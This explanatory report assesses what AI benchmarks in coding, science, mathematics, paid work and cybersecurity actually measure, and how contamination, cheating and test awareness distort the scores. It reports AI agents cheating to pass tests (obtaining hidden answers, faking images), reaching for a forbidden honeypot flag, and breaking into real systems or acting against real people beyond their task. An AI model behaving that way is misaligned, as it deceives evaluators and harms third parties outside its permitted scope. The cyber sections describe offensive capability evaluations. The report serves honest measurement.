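The 49.1% score is an average of the marks the solutions earned, not the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge. A solution that fails a blocking criterion earns no marks, and any other solution earns a weighted share of them. Since no solution can earn more than full marks, at least 49.1% of the solutions must have passed every blocking criterion if all tasks count equally. The share that passed is probably higher, because some of those solutions will have lost marks on smaller points.

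### Science questions with an answer key

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be hard for people outside the field, even with a search engine. Each has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

Opus 4.6 scored 91.3% and Mythos Preview 94.5%, a difference of about six questions. If the questions are treated as a sample of all those someone might have written, the standard error of this 3.2-point gap is about 2.6 points. Competing models scored similarly, with GPT-5.4 at 92.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3%. Any faulty questions would further reduce the room for improvement. The test can still show that a model is far below the frontier, but it can't show which frontier model is best at science.

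Safeguards now affect the score far more than differences between these models do. Vals AI, an independent testing company, scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused. The score fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

Humanity's Last Exam was designed to stay difficult for longer than earlier benchmarks. Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety collected 2,500 questions from specialists in more than 100 subjects, from ancient languages to mathematics. They accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. When Phan and colleagues published the exam in early 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set.

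By April 2026 Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools, compared with 40.0% for Opus 4.6 and 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 64.7% with tools, including web search and code execution, and a limit of 3 million tokens per question. Without tools, a model has to rely on what it learned in training and what it can work out, so the higher score partly reflects being able to look up obscure facts.

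Progress after April was uneven. Vellum, a company that makes software for building AI products, lists Fable 5.1's September scores as 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them. The tool-assisted score had risen by only 0.3 points in five months, while the unassisted one had risen by 4.1. Two months later, Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the small tool-assisted gain before then did not mean the test was nearly exhausted.

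Independent results tend to be lower. Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5 at 53%, while Anthropic reported 57.8% without tools. The model refused 9% of the questions in the independent run, which probably explains part of the difference.

### When the answer key is wrong

A benchmark can also mark a right answer wrong because its answer key is mistaken. FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI for science, checked the official answers to the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), it reported that the research directly contradicted 29% of them. The exam's makers also reviewed questions in these fields and put the figure at about 18%.

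Even 18% seems high for questions written by specialists, but the way the makers chose the questions helps explain it. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers, and the models of the time can answer 80% of the other 950 correctly. Keeping only the questions that models "fail" removes 760 good ones and leaves 190. Nearly all of the 50 bad ones stay, because a correct answer doesn't match the key and is marked wrong. This selection alone raises the share of questions with wrong official answers from 5% to about 21%.

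Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter much more when the best model scores 74.2% than when it scores 8%. If a tenth of the official answers were wrong, a perfect expert would score about 90%, and Fable 5.2 would be 16 points from the practical maximum, not 26. Errors can also distort the ranking of models, since a model that has memorized the official answers gets credit for repeating the mistakes.

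HLE's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis adopted it in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026) and measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68%. Because the question set is different, this score cannot be added to the series that began at 8%.

### Proofs and research mathematics

Scores on the April olympiad rose from 42.3% for Opus 4.6 to 97.6% for Mythos Preview. This result is more informative than the GPQA one because Opus 4.6 had plenty of room to improve and a model cannot guess a proof as it can a multiple-choice answer. The contest also took place after Anthropic finished collecting Mythos Preview's training data, so the model could not have memorized the solutions.

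The rise was a very large advance on Anthropic's previous model, but it only brought the company roughly level with OpenAI. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.4, which scored 95.2%, by one mark out of 42. Gemini 3.1 Pro was well behind at 74.4%. On SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, Mythos Preview led the best rival by 20 points.

Six problems are also a small sample of mathematics. Olympiad problems draw on a limited range of school-level topics and have short solutions, so students can train for them. FrontierMath (Glazer and colleagues, 2024) covers research-level subjects. At its release, it had several hundred unpublished problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days, and leading models solved fewer than 2%. Each problem has an answer, such as a large number, that a computer can check, so no judge is needed. But a model can sometimes find the right answer without being able to prove it.

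FrontierMath stopped being a difficult test in less than two years. The writer Benjamin Todd, who reviewed AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, now has a companion set of problems that mathematicians had not solved. Nobody can leak the answer to an open problem, and a solution is valuable regardless of its effect on a benchmark score.

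Developers have started to report research results alongside benchmark scores. Anthropic's November announcement reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in black-hole physics. The models also took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. Such results show that a model can do something hard at least once, but not how often it succeeds, because developers have little reason to list failed attempts in a launch announcement.

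### Paid projects and easy questions

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to ordinary work by testing agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's instructions and files and must deliver finished work. Human judges compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects judged acceptable.

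The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. In a July 2026 update, Fable 5 scored 16.1%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Center for AI Safety's results. The harness had also changed. It now included a second agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, while the others had a limit of $50. Some of the rise from 2.5%, and some of Fable 5's lead, therefore comes from the new harness and the larger budget.

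The US shutdown order in June interrupted the test after Fable 5 had completed 218 of the 240 projects. If it had failed the other 22, its score would have fallen from 16.1% to 14.6%, and it would still have been in first place. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and Astra. Even if the setups differed, a rise from 16.1% to 41.3% in four months is large, and it matches the direction of the coding results. Scores are lower than on most academic tests because one serious defect can make a whole project unacceptable to a client.

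Human judging makes the index expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the judges with AI. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times its true score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model. A judge could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model in the right software and inspecting its shape, which is the sort of work the agents were bad at.

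Epoch AI ran a similar check using its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in October that Fable 5.1 and Astra met 65% of the marking criteria on average. They suggest that benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness partly because test makers favour tasks that are easy to grade and partly because developers sometimes train models for the tests. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two in Epoch's overall capability ranking, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Tasks from one organization are a narrow sample, but the people marking them knew what good work looked like.

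Most of these tests use hard tasks, so they show what a model can do at its best. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers instead wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When a question counted as correct only if a model got it right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions, the average for those five fell to 86%.

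Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A model that can write an olympiad proof may therefore still misread a simple picture. Such errors accumulate in agents, which have to get many easy steps right in a row. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent and go unnoticed, it will finish a 50-step job without an error only about 22% of the time.

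## What cyber benchmarks measure

A cyberattack also depends on getting many steps right in a row, and the steps call for different skills. An attacker has to find a vulnerability in software the target uses, then turn it into a working exploit. That usually gives access to only one machine, and rarely the one with the valuable data, so the attacker then has to look for passwords and weak settings that lead from one machine to the next.

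Most cyber benchmarks measure only one of these skills, so a jump on one benchmark may say little about the others.

### Security puzzles

The oldest tests are capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. The model gets access to a small program or website with a deliberate weakness, and it succeeds if it breaks in and retrieves a hidden string, the flag. Marking is simple because the string is either right or wrong. But unlike a model doing a CTF task, a real attacker can't count on the target having an exploitable flaw, the code being short, or one break-in being enough.

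These puzzles are now largely too easy for frontier models. Cybench, a public set of 40, is saturated. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's internal set, according to the security vendor Penligent, and OpenAI retired that set before it tested Astra. OpenAI also retired CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in web applications.

The UK's AISI has a harder set of 96 short tasks at four levels. A data analyst with little security knowledge could solve the easiest, while the hardest, the expert tasks, typically need ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

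Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's next expert results as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview's score changed by more than four points between the two reports, so GPT-5.5's lead of less than three points does not establish which model is better. AISI also uses the short tasks to estimate how long a task models can complete, and it reported that Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt.

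A puzzle is self-contained only if the test software prevents the model from acting outside it. In July 2026, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one AISI challenge.

### Finding a flaw

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, rather than on puzzles. The vulnerabilities, all since patched, come from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs into programs to find bugs. The model gets the project's code from before the patch and a short description of the flaw, which usually gives its type and rough location, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw.

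The harness runs that input on the unpatched and patched versions of the program, both with extra checks that halt the program when it misuses memory. The model succeeds if only the unpatched version crashes. This is much like a SWE-bench task in reverse, since the model must demonstrate the bug instead of fixing it. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a publicly reported vulnerability.

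The best systems in the original study succeeded on about 20% of tasks. Opus 4.6 later scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83%. LLM Stats, a score tracker, lists the Mythos Preview score as self-reported. The benchmark has so many tasks that the 16-point difference is about ten times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it.

CyberGym has since become less useful for distinguishing the leading models. In June, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Each model's lead over the next is only about 1.4 standard errors. The attainable maximum is also below 100%. Human reviewers judged 96% of the 300 task descriptions they checked to be adequate, so roughly one task in 25 may not give a model enough information to identify the right flaw.

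The score measures something easier than discovery, because the description reveals that a flaw exists and roughly where to look. CyberGym has a harder setting that supplies only the code, but the headline scores do not use it. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran agents in that setting on 431 projects and found 25 zero-days, even with the much weaker models of the time. The benchmark also covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs. These are among the most dangerous flaws, but many real break-ins start with a stolen password or a badly configured server.

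A crash also shows only that an attacker can reach the flaw, not that the flaw gives the attacker any control. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that in April Anthropic knew of no public exploit benchmark hard enough for Mythos Preview. Academic researchers published two such benchmarks within weeks.

### Turning a flaw into an exploit

ExploitBench starts where CyberGym stops. It covers 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and for each one the model gets a description, the vulnerable source code and the patch. An attacker is in a similar position when they study a security update and try to exploit the flaw before everyone has installed the fix.

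*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) groups its 16 steps into five stages. An automatic checker tests each step with values that change on every run, so a model can't pass by printing a remembered answer. V8's usual defences stay on, including a sandbox that keeps a web page's data away from the rest of the program's memory.

The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a stage at least once in three attempts.

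| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gained some control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is not very informative, because the patch shows the model which lines are faulty. The models' results diverge at the sandbox, which Mythos Preview got past on more than half the flaws, while the eight publicly available models in the study almost never did. GPT-5.5 did complete one exploit with OpenAI's own coding harness. Most of the public models' failed runs ended before the 300-turn limit, so a higher limit alone would probably not have closed the gap.

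Memory of published exploits is also unlikely to explain all of Mythos Preview's success. In one case the model carried out a plan that Lee had discussed privately with another exploit developer and dismissed as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about that technique.

ExploitBench's headline score gives credit for partial progress. Nine of the 16 steps come before the escape from the sandbox, so a model could score 56% without escaping once. In July the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, measured Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% but completed no exploits. The most capable models completed 20 of 41 on average. OpenAI says that Astra's later perfect score may be inflated because its training data included some of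 these flaws, and Astra scored much lower on newer ones.

Even a complete ExploitBench exploit is not ready to use in a real attack. Lee and Brumley do not test whether it would work when the attacker doesn't know the target's exact software version, or whether it would evade security software. In a real browser, it would give an attacker control of roughly one tab, and the attacker would need another flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

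*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers much more software. It contains 898 known flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model gets the code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has to run code with privileges it should not have and use them to read a flag. In the main test, each model had one attempt of up to two hours per flaw, with several standard defences switched off.

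Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits, GPT-5.5 produced 120, GPT-5.4 produced 54 and Opus 4.6 produced 15. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel, the hardest of the three groups, with 22 exploits to 12.

These totals count only exploits of the intended flaw. In all, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, often by exploiting an easier flaw they found while studying the assigned one. The stricter count is better for comparing models on the same problem. But any working flaw is enough for an attacker, and when all flags are counted, Mythos Preview's lead shrinks from 31% to 8%.

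When the researchers switched the standard defences back on and reran the successful attacks, 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits and 21 of GPT-5.5's 120 still worked.

Percentage scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym are not comparable. Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench with the defences on, but only 21% of the V8 flaws in ExploitGym with them off. In ExploitBench, the model had the patch, three attempts and no two-hour limit, and the flaws came from a list of known V8 exploits. Some flaws in ExploitGym may be impossible to exploit, so nobody knows its highest attainable score.

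Later ExploitGym scores are much higher than those from May, when 157 exploits amounted to 17.5%. Neowin reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber reached 39.5% in June, and Astra reached 42.4% in September, according to Noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*. Part of the rise comes from changes to the test. For Astra, OpenAI used a revised set of 869 flaws and limited tokens instead of time. In the original study, Mythos Preview was still completing new exploits well after two hours, so removing the time limit would have raised its score too. Even if OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.5-Cyber under the same conditions, Astra's lead is only about 1.2 standard errors.

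GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview at reproducing known flaws and solving puzzles, but not at building exploits for well-defended software. The two models scored within three points of each other on CyberGym and AISI's expert puzzles. On ExploitBench, with the sandbox on, Mythos Preview produced 18 complete exploits and GPT-5.5 produced none. These results only partly support the sceptics who, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts, called the alarm over Mythos Preview exaggerated because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on a range of cyber benchmarks.

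### Finding and exploiting in one task

Two smaller tests require the model to find a flaw and then exploit it. Anthropic's SCONE-bench uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The model tries to steal the funds in a simulation, and its score is the amount it steals. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts that real thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. With up to eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview broke all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. A score in dollars is easy to understand, but a few contracts that hold large sums can determine it. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from being the only model to break every contract.

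OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software OpenAI uses to confine its own AI agents. All but one of the targets' flaws are zero-days, which a model can't have read about. Astra broke 10 targets and Sol broke one. The gain is only nine targets, but that is too large to be due to chance.

### Moving through a network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines in four separate parts of a network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, so the range does not test whether it can break in.

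The table shows how far several models got within AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | no figure |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | no figure |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models by July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

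Average progress through an attack and the number of completed attacks measure different things. Kimi K3 got about as far as Opus 4.6 on average, but it completed the attack once and Opus 4.6 never did. One complete attack would worry a company more than ten that stalled halfway. The average is better for tracking progress, because it can rise before any model completes the attack.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the cyber range The Last Ones, ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Both models nearly completed the range on average, so it will soon have little room to show further improvement.

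AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the equipment that runs machinery in places such as power stations. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint and GPT-5.5 both failed to complete it. Both got stuck on ordinary office computing steps before reaching the industrial ones, so their failures are weak evidence of whether they could attack industrial machinery. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the same problem for both models. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

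Results on both ranges depend heavily on the token budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of completed steps, and the researchers saw no plateau. A model that fails at 100 million tokens might therefore succeed with more.

A full run costs much less than 20 hours of an expert's time. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, and with open-weight models it cost $46 (GLM-5.2) and $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro). But the cheaper models got less far. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

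### Ranges without defenders

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. Nobody watches for intruders, and the machines lack the security software that would normally detect them. A model is also not penalized for setting off an alarm. A real company may lock out an intruder within minutes for trying hundreds of passwords, while a model on The Last Ones can keep trying until its tokens run out. The builders also made sure that a route to the end exists, and a real network may not have one.

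AISI concludes that leading models can attack small, weakly defended networks on their own once they have a foothold. It does not claim that they could successfully attack well-defended ones. The finding is still serious because many small organizations have no security staff.

In April AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to attacks, because the best models would soon do too well on undefended ranges to be told apart. In May it was adding active defences, but the versions it described in July still had none. Its account of the Kimi K3 test, last updated in August, lists the same missing defences.

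Some newer tests include defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open collection of cyber ranges, has software on the target machines that tries to block malicious code. Some agents altered their code to get past it, but they left signs that a defender could have noticed, and their results varied widely between runs. They also missed less obvious ways in and struggled with long sequences of steps after the first break-in. The study came out in June, before Sol and Astra, so newer models may do better.

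AISI has also let several frontier models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own cloud system, which has the same detection tools as the live version. Every model found something worth patching. This test is more realistic than one on a purpose-built range, but testing on one organization's system does not produce a standard score for comparing models.

### Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra

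The security company Irregular compared Astra with Sol on all three attack skills and on how well they avoid detection. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three sets of tests, which the company ran in cooperation with OpenAI.

FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on real, current software and devices. Each one gives the model a goal, such as running code on a particular system, but has no planted flaw or prepared route. Some require a zero-day, and others require exploiting a known flaw in a realistic setup. CyScenarioBench has ten long attack scenarios in which a model must plan, adapt and recover from failed steps. The Atomic Challenges are 22 short tasks that test individual skills.

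| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
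| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

The overall rise on FrontierCyber, from 34 challenges to 86, is more than five standard errors. This is stronger evidence than a similar rise on a benchmark of known flaws, because a model cannot have memorized a flaw that nobody has published. Astra found zero-days that Sol had missed. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's outer sandbox, so a complete attack would have needed another flaw.

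The split by difficulty is harder to interpret. Sol's success rate was slightly higher on Hard challenges (17%) than on Easy ones (14%). Astra did much better on Easy challenges than on the rest, but better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular assigned the labels by predicted difficulty, and its predictions evidently did not match how hard the challenges were for these models. One likely reason is that nobody knows how difficult an unplanted flaw is to find until someone finds it. Astra's 39% on Hard therefore describes its performance on that group of targets and does not show that it has mastered the easier levels.

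Sol's failure on all seven Elite challenges is also weak evidence that they are harder for it than the Hard ones, because it would have had a 27% chance of failing all seven (0.83^7) even if they were no harder. For Astra that chance is only 3% (0.61^7), so the Elite challenges probably are harder for it. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

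Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench more than doubled. It solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, while Sol solved six. OpenAI says that if both models had the same price per token, each success across all three sets would cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make more attempts and succeed more often.

Evasion was the only one of the three Atomic scores with much room to rise, and it barely moved. Evasion means avoiding detection, which AISI's undefended ranges do not require. The sample is small, with only 22 Atomic Challenges in total. Still, a model that improves at everything except evasion would gain much more on an undefended range than against a company that monitors its network.

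## Leaked answers, cheating and models that notice the test

A high score on any test can be poor evidence of ability. The model may have seen the answers during training or satisfied the grader without doing the task. It may also change its behaviour because it has noticed that someone is grading or monitoring it, which is mainly a problem for safety tests.

### Answers in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on large collections of public text and code, and many benchmarks draw on the same material. SWE-bench tasks come from open-source projects, so a recent copy of a project's code includes the official fixes. Developers filter out benchmark material before training, but some gets through. When Anthropic checked Mythos Preview's results on three versions of SWE-bench, it found signs of memorization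 in all three. In one task the model worked out, built and tested its own fix, but its final code contained the same helper functions as the official fix.

Anthropic screened the results to find out how much of the gain came from memory. A Claude model compared every solution with the official fix and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorized the fix. The Claude model counted distinctive matching comments as evidence, along with identical code that could reasonably have been written another way. It disregarded similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also searched for long stretches of matching comments.

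Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by each model. If any attempt by any model looked suspicious, the task was flagged and Anthropic removed it from all the models' scores. Suppose Mythos Preview solves 470 of 500 tasks and Opus 4.6 solves 404, a lead of 13.2 points. The checks flag 60 tasks, of which Mythos Preview solved all and Opus 4.6 solved 38. On the remaining 440 tasks the scores are 93.2% and 83.2%, so the lead falls to 10 points.

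No single probability separates remembering an answer from solving the problem, so Anthropic repeated the calculation at every cut-off. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead throughout, although the results became erratic at the strictest cut-offs, which left fewer than about 30 tasks. At a cut-off of 0.7, the screen removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark, and the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The remaining lead was at least 9.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 20.9 on SWE-bench Pro.

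When Anthropic loosened the filter to put suspicious tasks back, Opus 4.6's score fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The suspicious tasks were evidently harder than average for Opus 4.6 but not for Mythos Preview. Anthropic accepts that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of them, but the model may also have done better on them because it is more capable.

The screen is good evidence that copied code does not account for most of the gain. It cannot rule out subtler effects of memorization, because it detects only similar text. A model that had memorized how a project fixed a bug, but wrote the fix differently, would probably pass the screen. Anthropic also points to similar gains on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data, but outsiders cannot check those. *How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis, still lists possible memorization as a concern about the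 SWE-bench Pro result.

Another way to check for memorization is to change the questions. CharXiv Reasoning tests whether models can interpret charts from scientific papers, and Anthropic found most of its questions and answers in Mythos Preview's training data. Anthropic rewrote 100 items so that the answers changed, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model relying on memorized answers should do worse on the new versions, but Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better. Memorization probably contributed little to the scores. However, the rise for all three models suggests that the new questions were slightly easier, which could hide a small effect from memorization.

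The effect of contamination could sometimes be larger than the gain in score. On BrowseComp, a web-search test, Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of questions correctly without searching the web or thinking first. Some of its longer answers contained deduction, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% accuracy among its short answers a better upper limit on memorization. Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6 on this test was only 3.2 points. Opus 4.6 may have memorized answers too, so these figures don't show whether the newer model is better at finding information.

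### A retest on recent flaws

The surest way to avoid leaked answers is to use questions created after the developer collected the training data. OpenAI did this after Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the V8 exploit test. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

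The 20 flaws in OpenAI's newer version of the test became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5% at best. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits, which it could not have done by remembering published flaws.

The new test also differs in difficulty, so the fall from 100% to 39.0% does not measure how much Astra had memorized. OpenAI notes that the new test includes official Chrome releases and that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit fully. Comparing two models on the same new flaws is more informative. Sol looked fairly close to Astra on the old test, with 78.5%, but was far behind on the new one. GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of Astra, showed the same pattern, scoring 81.7% on the old test and at most 5.5% on the new one. The old benchmark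 therefore inflated the scores and hid much of the difference between the models.

However, twenty flaws are a small sample. With Sol at 11.5%, Astra's lead is at least 2.1 standard errors. The appendix to the system card gives Astra a lower score of 31.5%, which would reduce the lead to about 1.6 standard errors. SRE-Bench strengthens the case for a real gain, because Astra beat Sol by 32 points there on programs that the benchmark's makers had written privately to avoid contamination.

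Fresh tests also go out of date. Once researchers publish the flaws and explain how to exploit them, developers may collect that material for the next model's training. It will then be unclear whether a later model's score on the same 20 flaws reflects skill or recall of the published answers.

### Passing without doing the task

Cheating, also called reward hacking, means satisfying the grader without doing the task as intended. A coding agent might look for the expected answers instead of writing a program that computes them. Training can encourage this because it rewards results that pass a check, and a check never covers everything people want from the task. Unlike contamination, cheating happens during the test, so testers can look for it in the record of the model's actions and reasoning.

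In June METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. It was trying to measure Sol's time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers in some runs. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although this finding is unfavorable to the company.

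METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. Counting it as a success instead can change the result greatly. The table takes METR's results for Sol from The Decoder and the earlier GPT-5.4 results from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.4 time horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 5.7 hours | 11.3 hours |
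| Counted as success | 13 hours | More than 270 hours |

The time horizon roughly doubles from GPT-5.4 to Sol under the strict rule and rises more than twentyfold under the lenient one. The choice of rule also changes whether Sol ranks above Mythos Preview. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, which is above Sol's strict result and far below its lenient one.

METR does not consider any of the Sol estimates reliable. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, and the resulting estimate of 270 hours is far longer than the tasks in the test. Counting it as failure can make the estimate too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task without cheating. That estimate could also be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

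Cheating matters most on long tasks, which separate the best models. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, says that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. If a newer model attempts more of these tasks and also cheats more often, its score can jump without a matching rise in ability.

OpenAI tested for cheating with a honeypot, a trap that gives a model the chance to misbehave. It took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym and placed a second flag outside the system the model was allowed to attack. At maximum effort and without production safeguards, Sol made a substantial attempt to get the forbidden flag in 55.4% of runs. Astra made none, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI designed this test after its agents, working on ExploitGym, went as far as breaking into systems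 at the AI company Hugging Face to seek test answers. Because OpenAI picked exceptionally hard problems, Sol's rate is not an estimate for ExploitGym as a whole.

Developers try to prevent cheating and correct scores when it happens. For Astra, OpenAI ran a version of ExploitGym that keeps the test environment offline and uses an AI judge to check captured flags. In PostTrainBench Lite, where an agent has to improve another AI model, a judge gives zero to any run it classifies as cheating, for example because the agent trained the model on the test data. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviews the record of each attempt, and Anthropic marks an answer wrong if the tested model looked it up on a site about the exam.

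Sometimes the test itself is at fault. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. It was not supposed to know that only one would, but some versions of the model worked this out from the name of a setting in the test software. OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason. A judge that looks for dishonest behaviour could miss this kind of problem, because the model only has to read information that the testers left in view.

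### Noticing the test

A model can also reason about the test without cheating. OpenAI calls it "verbalized metagaming" when a model uses its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to consider how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The term comes from tabletop games, where metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

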